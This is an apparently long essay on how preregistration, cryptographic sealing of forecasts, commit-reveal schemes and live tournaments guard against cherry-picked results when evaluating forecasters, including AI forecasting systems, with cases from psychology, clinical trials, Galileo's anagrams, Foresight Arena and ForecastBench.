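Also in 2011, a leading psychology journal published what looked like evidence of precognition, the ability to sense future events. In *Feeling the Future*, Daryl Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, eight of which had significant results. In the first, 100 people guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or right of a screen. They were right 53.1 percent of the time when the picture was erotic, and did no better than chance with other pictures.

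Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, objected that Bem had partly been exploring. His first experiment used five kinds of picture, and if the cheerful ones had produced the effect, he could have explained that result instead. The result for erotic pictures had about a 1 percent probability of arising by chance, but with five independent kinds of picture, the chance of at least one result that strong is about 5 percent. In another experiment, Bem tested men and women separately, although he had noted that earlier research found no consistent difference between them. Readers of Bem's paper could not tell how many other comparisons he had tried and dropped.

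Bem had once advised students to "go on a fishing expedition" in their data. Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed that this can lead to discoveries, but they wanted researchers to say when they had done it and then test what they found on new data. They also suggested a check from outside the laboratory. Someone who could guess colours correctly at roulette 53.1 percent of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 a spin, would have a 48.6 percent chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. Casinos still make a profit, which suggests that people don't have this ability.

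The paper worried psychologists because Bem's methods were fairly ordinary, and if they could produce evidence for precognition, they could produce evidence for almost anything. Researchers therefore repeated the experiments with plans fixed in advance. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reported three preregistered attempts to replicate one of the other experiments, all of which failed. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger replication of the picture experiment. Its design was agreed on by 29 experts, 15 who believed Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not. Participants guessed right 49.89 percent of the time.

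*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of precognition with 26,483 participants in total. The first found no precognition, but the researchers noticed that people had guessed right slightly less often than chance, 49.48 percent of the time. They tested this pattern as the hypothesis of a second study, and it held up. People guessed right in 49.65 percent of about 127,000 new trials, a result that chance would produce about once in 77 attempts. In a third study of 217,800 trials, the rate was 50.07 percent. The researchers think the second result was most likely a false positive.

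They had done what Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend, and still got a result that disappeared. Preregistration keeps the false-positive rate near 5 percent for each test, which is much lower than 61 percent. But if 40 developers each preregister a test of a system with no skill, about two of the systems will pass.

### Results with and without registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, which required the researchers to name their main outcome in advance, and only 2 (8 percent) found such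 a benefit.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If none of these were among the two successes, as many as 14 trials, or 56 percent, could have reported a positive result by choosing their main outcome afterwards. That is almost exactly the earlier rate. The match is partly luck, since researchers before 2000 didn't always pick their best outcome, but it shows that the effect of choosing outcomes afterwards could be large enough to explain the whole drop.

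Routine heart care was also improving around 2000, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish the cause. They do rule out the explanation that later trials compared treatments with established drugs instead of placebos, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed.

Among trials whose main outcome was illness or death, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and only 1 of 21 afterwards. So the drop can't be explained by a move to harder outcomes either, even though 10 of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths.

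Psychologists have a stricter form of preregistration called a registered report. A journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect any data and, if it accepts the plan, promises to publish the paper whatever the results. Later changes have to be minor, and an editor must approve them. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. The format prevents researchers from changing their hypotheses and journals from rejecting a study because it found no effect.

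In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

The 96 percent success rate would be suspicious even without the comparison. Suppose a typical study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists, which is a common target. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, only 80 percent of their studies would succeed. To reach 96 percent honestly, they would have to test almost only true hypotheses and use far larger samples than that target requires. So failures must be either missing from the ordinary literature or turned into successes. The 44 percent is harder to interpret, because researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas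 they doubt.

Parapsychology gives a cleaner test of whether registration removes false positives, because most scientists expect the true effects to be zero. From 1976, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* invited researchers to submit their plans before collecting data, and promised to judge them on the design. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared the papers accepted this way with the others the journal published over 17 years. Two of the three counted the hypotheses and results without knowing which papers the journal had accepted in advance. In the papers accepted in advance, 11 of 131 tests (8.4 percent) were significant, against 66 of 232 (28.4 percent) in the others. If psychic powers don't exist, about 5 percent should be significant by chance, and 8.4 percent is within the margin of error.

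However, the authors had chosen for themselves which route to take, and the journal didn't keep the original plans, so nobody can check how closely the authors followed them. A follow-up by Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, used a registry at the University of Edinburgh that does keep plans. Its administrators asked for changes to nearly every plan, and researchers can't withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Sixteen percent of the registered hypotheses had significant results, against 46.6 percent of those in unregistered studies from the same journals.

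Sixteen percent is still about three times what chance should produce. Wiseman and Watt point out that registration does not prevent other flaws, such as cues that let participants work out the answer. Only 38 of the 53 studies registered as tests of a hypothesis had posted any results.

Ordinary registries, where no journal reviews the plan, may do less. Wiseman and Watt describe *Preregistration in practice*, in which van den Akker and colleagues compared psychology studies registered this way with unregistered ones. About 68 percent of results were positive in both groups. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registration helps only if somebody examines the plan closely. This is plausible and easy to act on, but it rests on comparing different fields.

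None of these projects assigned studies to registration at random. Careful researchers may be more likely to register, and they might have found fewer false positives anyway. Fewer positive results also don't necessarily mean more accurate results, because a badly designed study can miss a real effect. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They saw no difference in novelty but rated the registered reports higher for rigour, which is a little evidence against the worry about bad design.

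### Switched outcomes and a retracted paper

Registration can't prevent researchers from ignoring their own plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified beforehand. They found misreporting in 58 of 67 trials and wrote to the journals about every one. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that were supposed to prevent this. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the published papers left out 354 of the specified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial.

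These counts don't show that anyone switched outcomes to get a better result, and they include minor outcomes. But Wiseman and Watt cite research finding that even the main outcome in the paper differs from the registered one in about a third of registered clinical trials. An AI developer could do the same by registering a comparison with the market on all questions, then publishing a paper about how well calibrated the system was on political questions. Readers who saw the word "preregistered" probably wouldn't open the plan to check.

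Researchers can also overstate how much of a study they preregistered. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* on the benefits of rigorous methods, including preregistration. According to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the article reported that such methods had raised the replication rate of 16 findings to 86 percent, compared with 30 to 70 percent in some other analyses. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer challenged the article. The journal retracted it in September 2024, after an investigation that lasted more than seven months according to Jessica (2024), in the statistics blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*.

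*An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the journal's reasons. One was a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the article had said they were preregistered. The journal also said that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had misstated what the project was originally designed to test.

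The retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings were false or that rigorous methods are useless. A later project suggests that 86 percent would have been unusually high. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports successful replications of 151 of 274 claims, or 55 percent, from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of those papers predate the reforms, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure the effect of preregistration.

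Experts on research methods can make this mistake even in an article about research methods, so an AI company's marketing department can make it too. It would help if every paper listed its main claims next to the passages of the plan that cover them. Readers would then know that any claim without a matching passage was added after the plan, though it could still be true.

### Weak theories and late ideas

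Some psychologists think preregistration treats the wrong problem. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in a 2020 article that it can't improve a weak theory. If a prediction doesn't follow from a theory, its success or failure reveals little about the theory, however early someone registered it. If it does follow, other people can check the reasoning without knowing when the prediction was made. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes the related complaint that reforms such as preregistration are necessary but not sufficient, because a field could fill its journals with findings that replicate and still not combine them into an explanation.

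A supporter of preregistration can accept nearly all of this. Registration was never supposed to supply good ideas, and a theory that fails an honest test is at least easier to abandon. Szollosi's point also matters less for a test of forecasting skill. If a system reliably beats the market on new questions, it is a good forecaster even if nobody can explain why. An explanation matters when someone wants to know whether the system will still do well next year, or on an untested subject.

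Registering a broad claim in advance doesn't make it narrower, so a plan for an AI test needs a baseline as well as a date.

In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) argues that twelve harms Kerr attributed to forming hypotheses after seeing the results are overstated or unproven. His argument has some merit. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years before Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for it, and physicists rightly took that as strong evidence for the theory. Einstein couldn't adjust the theory to fit Mercury, so it didn't matter that he already knew the answer.

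This suggests that the date of an idea matters less than how many other ideas could have taken its place. If a developer publishes results for all ten subjects, a reader can allow for elections being the best of ten. Registration is useful because readers usually can't see the other nine. It is less necessary when all the results are visible, for example when a public leaderboard scores every system on every question in the same way.

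### Registering after a private trial

AI systems make it much easier to search for a good result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, showed this in June with experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. She crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible estimate, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for unusual answers, making 2,430 versions of the same experiment. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on a scale where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. A negative score means that the model's estimate moved away from the anchor.

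A researcher could choose three models from different companies and truthfully report that all of them showed a human-like bias. This would look like a careful check, but a different selection would have shown no bias. Some of the variation in results must be real, because models and questions differ, so it is more important to know which models and questions the researcher tried.

John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. At that rate, someone could run all 2,430 versions for $2,430 in about 20 hours. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because studies with human participants are slow and expensive enough to limit how many versions a researcher can try, while cheap experiments have no such limit.

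Because these tests are so easy to run, a developer may also be tempted to run one privately, see that it works, and then register it. Suppose a developer has 200 questions about past events and 20 versions of a forecasting system, none of which is better than the market. If each version has an independent 5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant lead over the market, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show it. The developer registers that version and runs it again on the same 200 questions. The lead will almost certainly reappear, because the outcomes haven't changed and the system will give much the same answers.

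This can't happen as easily in psychology, where a second run needs new participants, who are unlikely to repeat the first group's luck. A second run of an AI backtest on the same questions looks like a confirmation but adds almost no new evidence. On 200 new questions, the same version would have only a 5 percent chance of a significant lead.

The developer may honestly regard the first run as a check that the software works, and many prompts need several drafts before a model answers in the right format. In Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether those results influenced the final hypothesis. They also confirm that they haven't started collecting data. A dishonest researcher can lie on the form, and a cryptographic timestamp wouldn't expose the lie, because it can prove when someone registered a plan but not what they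 did before.

Machine-learning researchers often prefer another safeguard, publishing their code so that anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro supports this but notes that published code reproduces only the version the researcher kept and contains no sign of the other 19 versions.

In forecasting, registering the test before the outcomes exist is a simple way to make a private trial harmless. The developer can then rehearse on old questions as much as they like, since nothing they do can reveal how the new ones will turn out.

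### What an AI forecasting test should register

Vaccaro designed the template for experiments on how AI agents behave, such as how they negotiate or respond to moral dilemmas. It covers models, prompts and analysis in detail. A forecasting test needs most of the same entries, plus several on the questions and on how people turn free text into claims.

| What to fix | What the plan should contain | What someone could do by choosing later |
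|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its settings and the dates of use | Report whichever model did best |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction | Reword them until the score improves |
| Tools | Search services, date limits, and limits on time and spending | Allow a favoured system more searches |
| Number of runs | Runs per question and how to combine them | Report the luckiest run |
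| Questions | The full list or the rule for generating it, with resolution criteria | Drop a subject that went badly |
| Extraction rule | Who lists the claims, when, and what they do with "may" and "could" | List the sentences that came true |
| Matching rule | Which events or papers to search and how close a match must be | Loosen the rule until hits appear |
| Judge | The people, or the model and its instructions, and how to settle disagreements | Switch to a more generous judge |
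| Baseline | For example, the market price at the time of each forecast, or the hits from shuffled reports | Choose a weak rival |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals, unreadable answers and annulled questions | Treat failures as technical faults |
| Main result | One score, and the result that would count as failure | Report whichever score looks best |

Some of these entries can decide the outcome, even though they look like technicalities. Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so reporting the best of five runs will overstate a system's skill, just as reporting the best of several versions would, perhaps by enough to change the ranking of two close rivals. The matching rule can matter far more, as *HindSight* showed with its similarity threshold.

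The last row needs a number, because "We will test whether the system beats the market" lets a developer count any lead as a success. A better entry would be "over 350 settled questions, the system's average Brier score will be at least 0.02 lower than the market's, and otherwise we will report that it failed". The developer might still learn a lot from a lead of 0.01, but they couldn't present it as the result they had promised.

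Researchers can plan for surprises by stating in advance how they will respond. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who will switch to harder items if a pilot shows accuracy above 90 percent. In a forecasting plan, a developer might specify that the system gets one more attempt with the same prompt after an unreadable answer, and that a second unreadable answer counts as a forecast of 50 percent. Without such a rule, the developer has to decide how to handle each failed answer, possibly after learning what happened.

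Anything outside the plan can still go into the paper under an "exploratory" heading. A developer who notices an unexpected lead in forecasting elections should report it and then register a test on next year's elections. Given the experience of Walleczek and colleagues, it would be sensible to wait for a second test as well.

Mistakes and quiet changes can still go unrecorded between the plan and the paper. To prevent this in their precognition study, Kekecs and colleagues sent the data to a public repository as it arrived and asked outside auditors to monitor the project. This takes less work in an AI test, because a program can save every prompt and answer automatically. Someone other than the developer, if given the log, can then count the runs and compare the prompts with the plan.

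A long test may outlast the model being tested. If a company withdraws a model in the fourth month of a year-long test, the developer will want to continue with its successor, which is probably better. The plan should require separate scores for the two models' forecasts. Otherwise the developer can see which months went well before deciding whether the old model's forecasts still count.

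## Sealed forecasts and what a seal proves

Anyone can read a preregistered plan once the registry publishes it. Some forecasters want to prove when they made a claim but keep it secret until later, because rivals might copy it or revealing it might affect the event. They can use a sealed forecast, which has a provable date but stays closed until it is time to judge it. Astronomers did something similar four hundred years ago.

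### Discoveries hidden in anagrams

In July 1610, Galileo looked at Saturn and saw what he took to be three bodies, a large one between two small ones. He wanted to keep this secret until he could publish it, but he also wanted the credit if someone else announced it first. As Van Helden (1970) recounts in *The Study of Saturn's Rings, 1610-1675*, Galileo sent several scientists a string of 37 scrambled letters. In November he gave the solution, a Latin sentence stating that he had observed the highest planet to be triple.

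Meanwhile, the astronomer Johannes Kepler had rearranged the same 37 letters into a greeting to two companions of Mars. According to *From ciphers to confidentiality* (Biagioli, 2012), Kepler had already suggested that year that Mars might have two moons, so he found his own guess in Galileo's anagram. Astronomers discovered in 1877 that Mars does have two moons. If Galileo had still been alive and willing to lie, he could have used the same anagram to claim that discovery too.

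Galileo's real solution was wrong. In 1612 the two small bodies disappeared, and he wondered whether Saturn had "devoured his children". He had been looking at a ring, which was now edge-on to the Earth. The anagram proved that he had made his claim in 1610, but not that the claim was true.

The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens used an anagram for his 1655 discovery of Saturn's moon Titan, which gave him time to observe it for longer, according to *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (2012), a page from KNAW, the Dutch academy of sciences. When he revealed the solution in March 1656, he published a second anagram about his idea that Saturn has a ring. He was not yet sure of this, and KNAW says the anagram let him wait until he was. He published the solution in 1659.

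If Huygens had changed his mind about Saturn's ring, he could have left the anagram unsolved, and nobody would have known about the mistake. Biagioli mentions that the English scientist Robert Hooke published four discoveries as anagrams in 1675 and solved only some of them. Scientific academies later stored sealed notes for their authors. In 1860 the French academy gave itself the right to open unclaimed notes after a hundred years, but many remain closed.

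### How a modern seal works

Modern seals use a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. A common method, SHA-256, produces a code of 64 characters however long the text is. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. A method suits sealing only if nobody can in practice work out the text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. The second condition prevents an author from preparing two texts that fit one seal and choosing later which to reveal, as Galileo could have done with his anagram.

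A forecaster who wants to seal a forecast about the Suez Canal would take these steps:

1. Write out the forecast in full, with its probability, deadline and resolution criteria, and save the exact file.
2. Add a salt, which is a long string of random characters, and keep it secret.
3. Compute the hash of the forecast and the salt together.
4. Publish the hash somewhere that provides independent proof of the date. A newspaper advertisement would work. OpenTimestamps, a free service, uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers copy and that is extremely hard to rewrite.
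5. After the event, publish the forecast and the salt, so that anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The salt prevents people from guessing a short forecast from its hash. Without it, someone who knew that the text was either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which one matched. Stating a probability instead doesn't add much protection. A forecast given to the nearest hundredth of a percent has only 10,001 possible values, and a laptop can try them all in less than a second.

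Sealing several probabilities together makes them harder to guess, but a guesser can begin with the likely ones. If a system seals seven forecasts in whole percentages, each within ten points of a known market price, there are 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, combinations. A computer trying a million a second would need at most about half an hour. A random salt of 32 bytes has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

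Hash methods can also become obsolete. MD5 was once a standard method, but researchers learned to create pairs of texts with the same MD5 hash. Someone who seals a forecast about 2050 should therefore be ready to seal it again with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one.

### Commit, then reveal

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built these steps into Foresight Arena, where AI systems forecast the answers to Polymarket questions. In the commit stage, each system submits one hash, computed from a 32-byte salt and all its forecasts for a round of about seven questions. In the reveal stage, after the commitment deadline, the system publishes its forecasts and the salt. A program on a public blockchain recomputes the hash, checks that it matches, and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

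The two stages prevent systems from copying each other. If forecasts were visible immediately, a weak system could wait for a strong one to forecast and then submit nearly the same numbers. Market prices are still public, but a system that copies them gets zero on the main score, which compares its forecasts with the market's.

The paper's leaderboard shows simulated results. It places Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro slightly ahead of the market, but those names are only labels for simulated forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had no live results to report when they wrote the paper in April 2026. The paper offers a useful test design but no evidence about how well any of those models forecasts.

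Anyone with an Ethereum address, a kind of blockchain account, can enter Foresight Arena. Each agent may submit only one commitment per round, but a person can create any number of addresses. A developer could therefore enter a hundred agents and later advertise the best one.

### Sealing every possible answer

A forecaster can fake a perfect record on ten yes-or-no questions by sealing all 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sequences of answers, each with its own salt and a timestamp from before the events. One of them must be correct, and after the events he reveals it and deletes the rest. This looks like remarkable skill, because someone tossing a coin would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and anyone who checks the hash and the timestamp will find them genuine. The trick costs almost nothing, because OpenTimestamps can combine many hashes into one blockchain entry.

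He needs far fewer seals if he is content with eight right answers out of ten. For any three questions, either "all yes" or "all no" will have at least two right answers. For the other seven, a set of 16 sequences called a Hamming code always includes one with at least six right answers. Combining each of these 16 with both "all yes" and "all no" for the first three questions gives 32 sequences, which always include one with at least eight right answers.

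To prevent this, the evaluator should require the forecaster to publish a numbered list of all the hashes before the events. The rules should fix the length of the list in advance, so nobody can keep adding forecasts until one is likely to succeed. They should also require the forecaster to open every seal on a stated date, and give any forecast that stays closed a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. If the man with 1,024 sequences had to open them all, they would average five right answers out of ten, the same average expected from coin flips.

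Compulsory opening is hard to enforce if only the forecaster has the text and the salt, so someone independent should hold a copy. Huygens took a step in this direction in 1669, when he asked the Royal Society to keep anagrams of 14 propositions to secure his priority, according to the society's *Discoveries in anagrams*. The society could tell how many propositions he had deposited, but it would have needed his help to read them.

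These rules also need a way to stop people from entering under several names, such as an identity check. Otherwise the forecaster can register under 1,024 names and seal one sequence under each without breaking the rules.

### Timestamps that come too late

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, so it can't show that a plan came before results that are older than the timestamp. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examines whether official corrections to laws, technical standards and scientific papers reach the data used to train language models. Gracia wrote a plan for each step of the study, hashed it and sent the hash to OpenTimestamps, a service that timestamps files through the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps, the Bitcoin entry came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is his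 own logs.

The delay was probably innocent. Bitcoin adds a block of entries only about every ten minutes, so a researcher who sends off a hash and immediately starts a fast program may have results before the timestamp. Also, in one of the three steps, Gracia predicted that a model trained on legal texts would prefer the uncorrected wording at least 5 percentage points more often than its base model, but it preferred that wording slightly less often. People who forge a plan after seeing the results seldom include a prediction that failed. Still, he could have avoided any doubt by waiting for the Bitcoin entry before starting.

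Readers can also mistake a date written inside a sealed file for the date of the seal. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, October 2026) describes a program meant to detect biomedical topics that are about to grow. In August 2026, Gracia sealed a list of dates on which the program would have first noticed certain topics. For spatial transcriptomics, a way of mapping gene activity in tissue, the date was December 2018, seven years before the topic entered the official vocabulary for indexing biomedical papers. An email then described it as a position "sealed seven years before". Gracia recorded a correction, because the program had calculated the 2018 date in retrospect. The topic was already in the vocabulary when he sealed the list.

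### Twenty research topics a year

The paper is mainly about a set of sealed forecasts by Gracia that could still turn out wrong. He had looked for organizations that publish assessments of their own past lists of emerging topics, and found no company or public programme that does.

Gracia's program, which he calls a detector, picks twenty topics from the papers in the PubMed database up to 30 June of a given year. Three years later, a fixed rule classifies each topic. A topic succeeds if it has at least 100 papers that year and at least three times as many as in the year before the list. It fails if the number of papers has fallen by 30 percent or more. Any other result counts as neither. For a 2025 list, a topic with 50 papers in 2024 would need 150 in 2028, and one with 20 papers would need 100. About one in 70 of the topics he tracks grows this much.

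He first ran a backtest on the years from 2017 to 2022, which gave the detector 120 places to fill:

| How the 120 places were filled | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Burst detection, a published method for spotting sudden rises, on all tracked topics | 45 | 10 |
| At random from the detector's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The detector | 85 | 3 |
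| Best possible result | 114 | |

The detector first narrows all the topics to a set of candidates. Its final choices succeeded 47 times as often as random choices from all topics, but only 3.2 times as often as random choices from the candidates. Gracia uses the lower figure as his standard, which keeps the filter from making the final choices look better than they are. But the filter is part of the detector, so the higher figure could be a fair measure of the whole system if he had fixed everything before the outcomes.

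But he developed the detector over several months when the backtest's verdicts were already known. Nobody outside Loxyn can check how closely he fitted it to them, because the company owns the detector and hasn't published how it works. Loxyn sells lists that the detector produces, and Gracia declares a financial interest in the detector. The 85 successes cover only 63 different names, because a topic can appear on the lists for several years.

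Gracia tested whether trying many methods could have produced the result by luck. He shuffled the verdicts 20,000 times and each time recorded the best score from the large catalogue of statistical methods he had tried. The best score never exceeded 47, so picking the luckiest method from that catalogue can't explain a score of 85. The test doesn't rule out that months of adjustments had fitted the detector to these particular topics, because nobody readjusted the methods after each shuffle.

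He found one clear case of leakage himself. His backtest of a revised version of the detector used paper counts up to 2025 for every year, so it judged topics from 2021 using data that included the later decline in COVID-19 papers. Without the later data, the revised version did much worse. He had already sealed a list from the revised version, which became bet 2, and he left that bet in place.

There are six sealed bets, each with twenty topics:

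| Bet | Date of the list | Date of the seal | Version of the detector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 30 June 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Four versions that differ from the one in the backtest | Early 2029 |
| 5 | 30 June 2025 | 7 October 2026 | The version in the backtest | Early 2029 |
| 6 | 30 June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | The same version, with newer data | Early 2030 |

Gracia has committed to basing any claim about future performance on bets 5 and 6. Without that commitment, he could wait until 2029 and promote whichever of the five 2025 lists had done best.

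He has also stated how he will interpret the results. At the backtest's rates, a random choice from the candidates would average about 4.5 successes in twenty, and the detector about 14. If a list beats chance but falls short of the backtest rate, he will conclude that the backtest was too optimistic. If it doesn't beat chance, he will publish that the earlier success was an artefact. At the backtest's chance rate, a random list would have nine or more successes about 2 percent of the time if the topics were independent. Related topics can grow together, so nine successes would be weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

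Bet 6 is a cleaner test than bet 5. Gracia sealed bet 6 just over three months after the date of its list, but he sealed bet 5 more than fifteen months after the date of its list, when he could already see which topics had grown in the meantime. He says that for bet 5 the program read no papers from after June 2025 and that he did not change how it ranks topics, but part of its input dates from after that month.

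For both bets, he sealed each of the twenty topics separately with its own 16-byte salt, which lets him open one without revealing the others. Without salts, someone might have recovered the lists by trying one PubMed topic after another. He also sealed the set of candidates so he can't choose an easier comparison in 2029.

Outsiders can't count everything Gracia has sealed, because the timestamps cover manifests, files that list many hashes, and he shows these only to people who sign an agreement. He withdrew earlier versions of the first four lists because they repeated topics, then sealed new ones. He disclosed this, and the replacement could hardly have given him an advantage, since the verdict was more than two years away. The paper prints the hashes of all six lists, so he can't produce a seventh in 2029 and claim it was one of them.

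The judging is a bigger weakness. Loxyn will count the papers on each topic using rules it hasn't published, so outsiders can only approximate its counts with their own PubMed searches. Gracia plans to have a third party run future bets or hold the sealed files. It would be sensible to give someone the files for these six bets too, in case Loxyn no longer exists in 2029 or decides not to open them.

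### Hiding the outcome instead

Gracia has to wait more than two years for his first verdict. An evaluator can avoid the wait by using outcomes that already exist but that the forecasters haven't seen. The best-known example is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins.

Laboratories that have determined a protein's structure, or expect to soon, hold back the result and give the organizers of a prediction contest the sequence of amino acids that make up the protein. Teams receive only the sequence and must submit a predicted structure by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory's result. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so well that the organizers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins.

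CASP's organizers receive every prediction before the deadline and can count them all, so CASP doesn't need hashes. A team may submit up to five structures for each protein but must name its first choice, so readers can tell a good first guess from the best of five.

An unpublished structure can't be in a model's training data or search results, which gives CASP a large advantage over an ordinary backtest. But a few people know the answer, and one of them could tell a team. The published structure of a similar protein can also make a task easier than it looks. However, the main input in CASP is a protein's sequence, which nobody can slant towards the right answer the way they could slant the background page for Google's AI co-scientist.

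Evaluators could test AI systems in the same way on finished but unpublished clinical trials, surveys or laboratory experiments. They can't do this with elections or wars, because nobody knows the outcome before it becomes public.

### Secret and public forecasts

Nobody can act on a forecast while it is sealed. Suppose that in January an AI system seals a warning that a transformer serving a city district will probably fail in August. If the transformer does fail, the warning, opened in September, would be good evidence of the system's skill, but the district would already have lost power.

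A public warning might prevent the blackout it predicts and so appear wrong. If the system publishes an 80 percent chance of failure and the electricity company replaces the transformer in time, the forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.64, even though it may have been excellent.

Publishing a forecast can also help it come true. If Loxyn published its twenty topics and funders trusted the list, researchers might move into those topics to get grants. A topic with 40 papers in 2024 needs only 80 more a year by 2028 to succeed, and one large funding programme could fund many of those. The detector would then get credit for growth its own list had caused.

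Many forecasts, such as forecasts of rain, have no noticeable effect on the events they predict. In these cases, a dated public forecast is usually better than a sealed one, because anyone can count the forecasts and critics can challenge the wording before the outcome, as they did on AITRAP. A seal hides vague wording until it is too late to fix. If the sealed forecast says "expect growing turbulence", the seal proves only when it was written.

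Forecasters can avoid much of this trade-off by publishing the question and its resolution criteria and sealing only the probability. Foresight Arena does this and reveals the forecasts soon after the commitment deadline. Rivals therefore can't copy them in time, but other people may still be able to use them before the event.

Some forecasts are too dangerous to publish, such as a list of the places where a power grid is most likely to fail. The forecaster can give the full text to the grid's operator and publish only its hash. If the operator replaces a transformer because of the warning, the absence of a blackout won't show whether the warning was right. So the forecaster should also seal a second claim that the repair can't affect, such as which fault engineers will find when they take the old transformer apart.

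## Live tournaments and what they show about AI forecasters

A forecaster who doesn't need to keep forecasts secret can enter a live tournament instead of sealing them. The organizer publishes questions with resolution criteria, every entrant gives probabilities by the same deadline, and the organizer scores all the answers once the outcomes are known. ForecastBench, the contest between AI systems and superforecasters, requires answers to 95 percent of its questions and treats each missing answer as a forecast of 50 percent, so that entrants don't gain by skipping hard questions.

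Under these tournament rules, nobody can pick a claim out of an old report, stretch its meaning, leave out failed forecasts or look up the outcome. But the organizer still chooses the questions and the AI's opponent, and a developer can still enter many times and advertise only the best result.

### From Tetlock's experts to the superforecasters

The 284 experts whose excuses Philip Tetlock collected had taken part in an early contest of this kind. They commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and gave about 82,000 probabilities between the mid-1980s and 2003. A typical question had three possible answers. For example, a country's defence spending could rise, fall or stay about the same.

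On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer one chance in three. Simple formulas that extended recent trends did better. About 15 percent of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. They were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than outside them. Many could have pointed to impressive successes, but Tetlock compared their complete records with simple baselines.

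From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence agencies, ran a larger tournament with almost 500 questions on world events. Five research teams submitted daily probabilities, which IARPA compared with the combined forecast of a control group. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. By Tetlock's account, it beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

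The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and with or without training in probability. Teams were about 23 percent more accurate than individuals. Each year, the project named its most accurate 2 percent of forecasters "superforecasters", and about 70 percent of them kept that rank the following year. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2 percent would have kept it. Working with each other probably helped superforecasters keep their rank, but it can't explain how they first earned it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the tournament showed the value of tracking accuracy, because the records showed which people and methods deserved more weight.

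### ForecastBench and the forecasts of July 2024

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions, half from forecasting platforms ("market questions") and half from time series ("dataset questions"). AI systems have answered new rounds since the contest began, but superforecasters have answered only one, on 21 July 2024. The median forecast of the 39 who took part is still the human standard.

The AI systems and the superforecasters have mostly answered different questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions that have settled, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, which puts the superforecasters ahead by 0.017. An AI system likewise gets credit for its lead over the market on the questions it answered.

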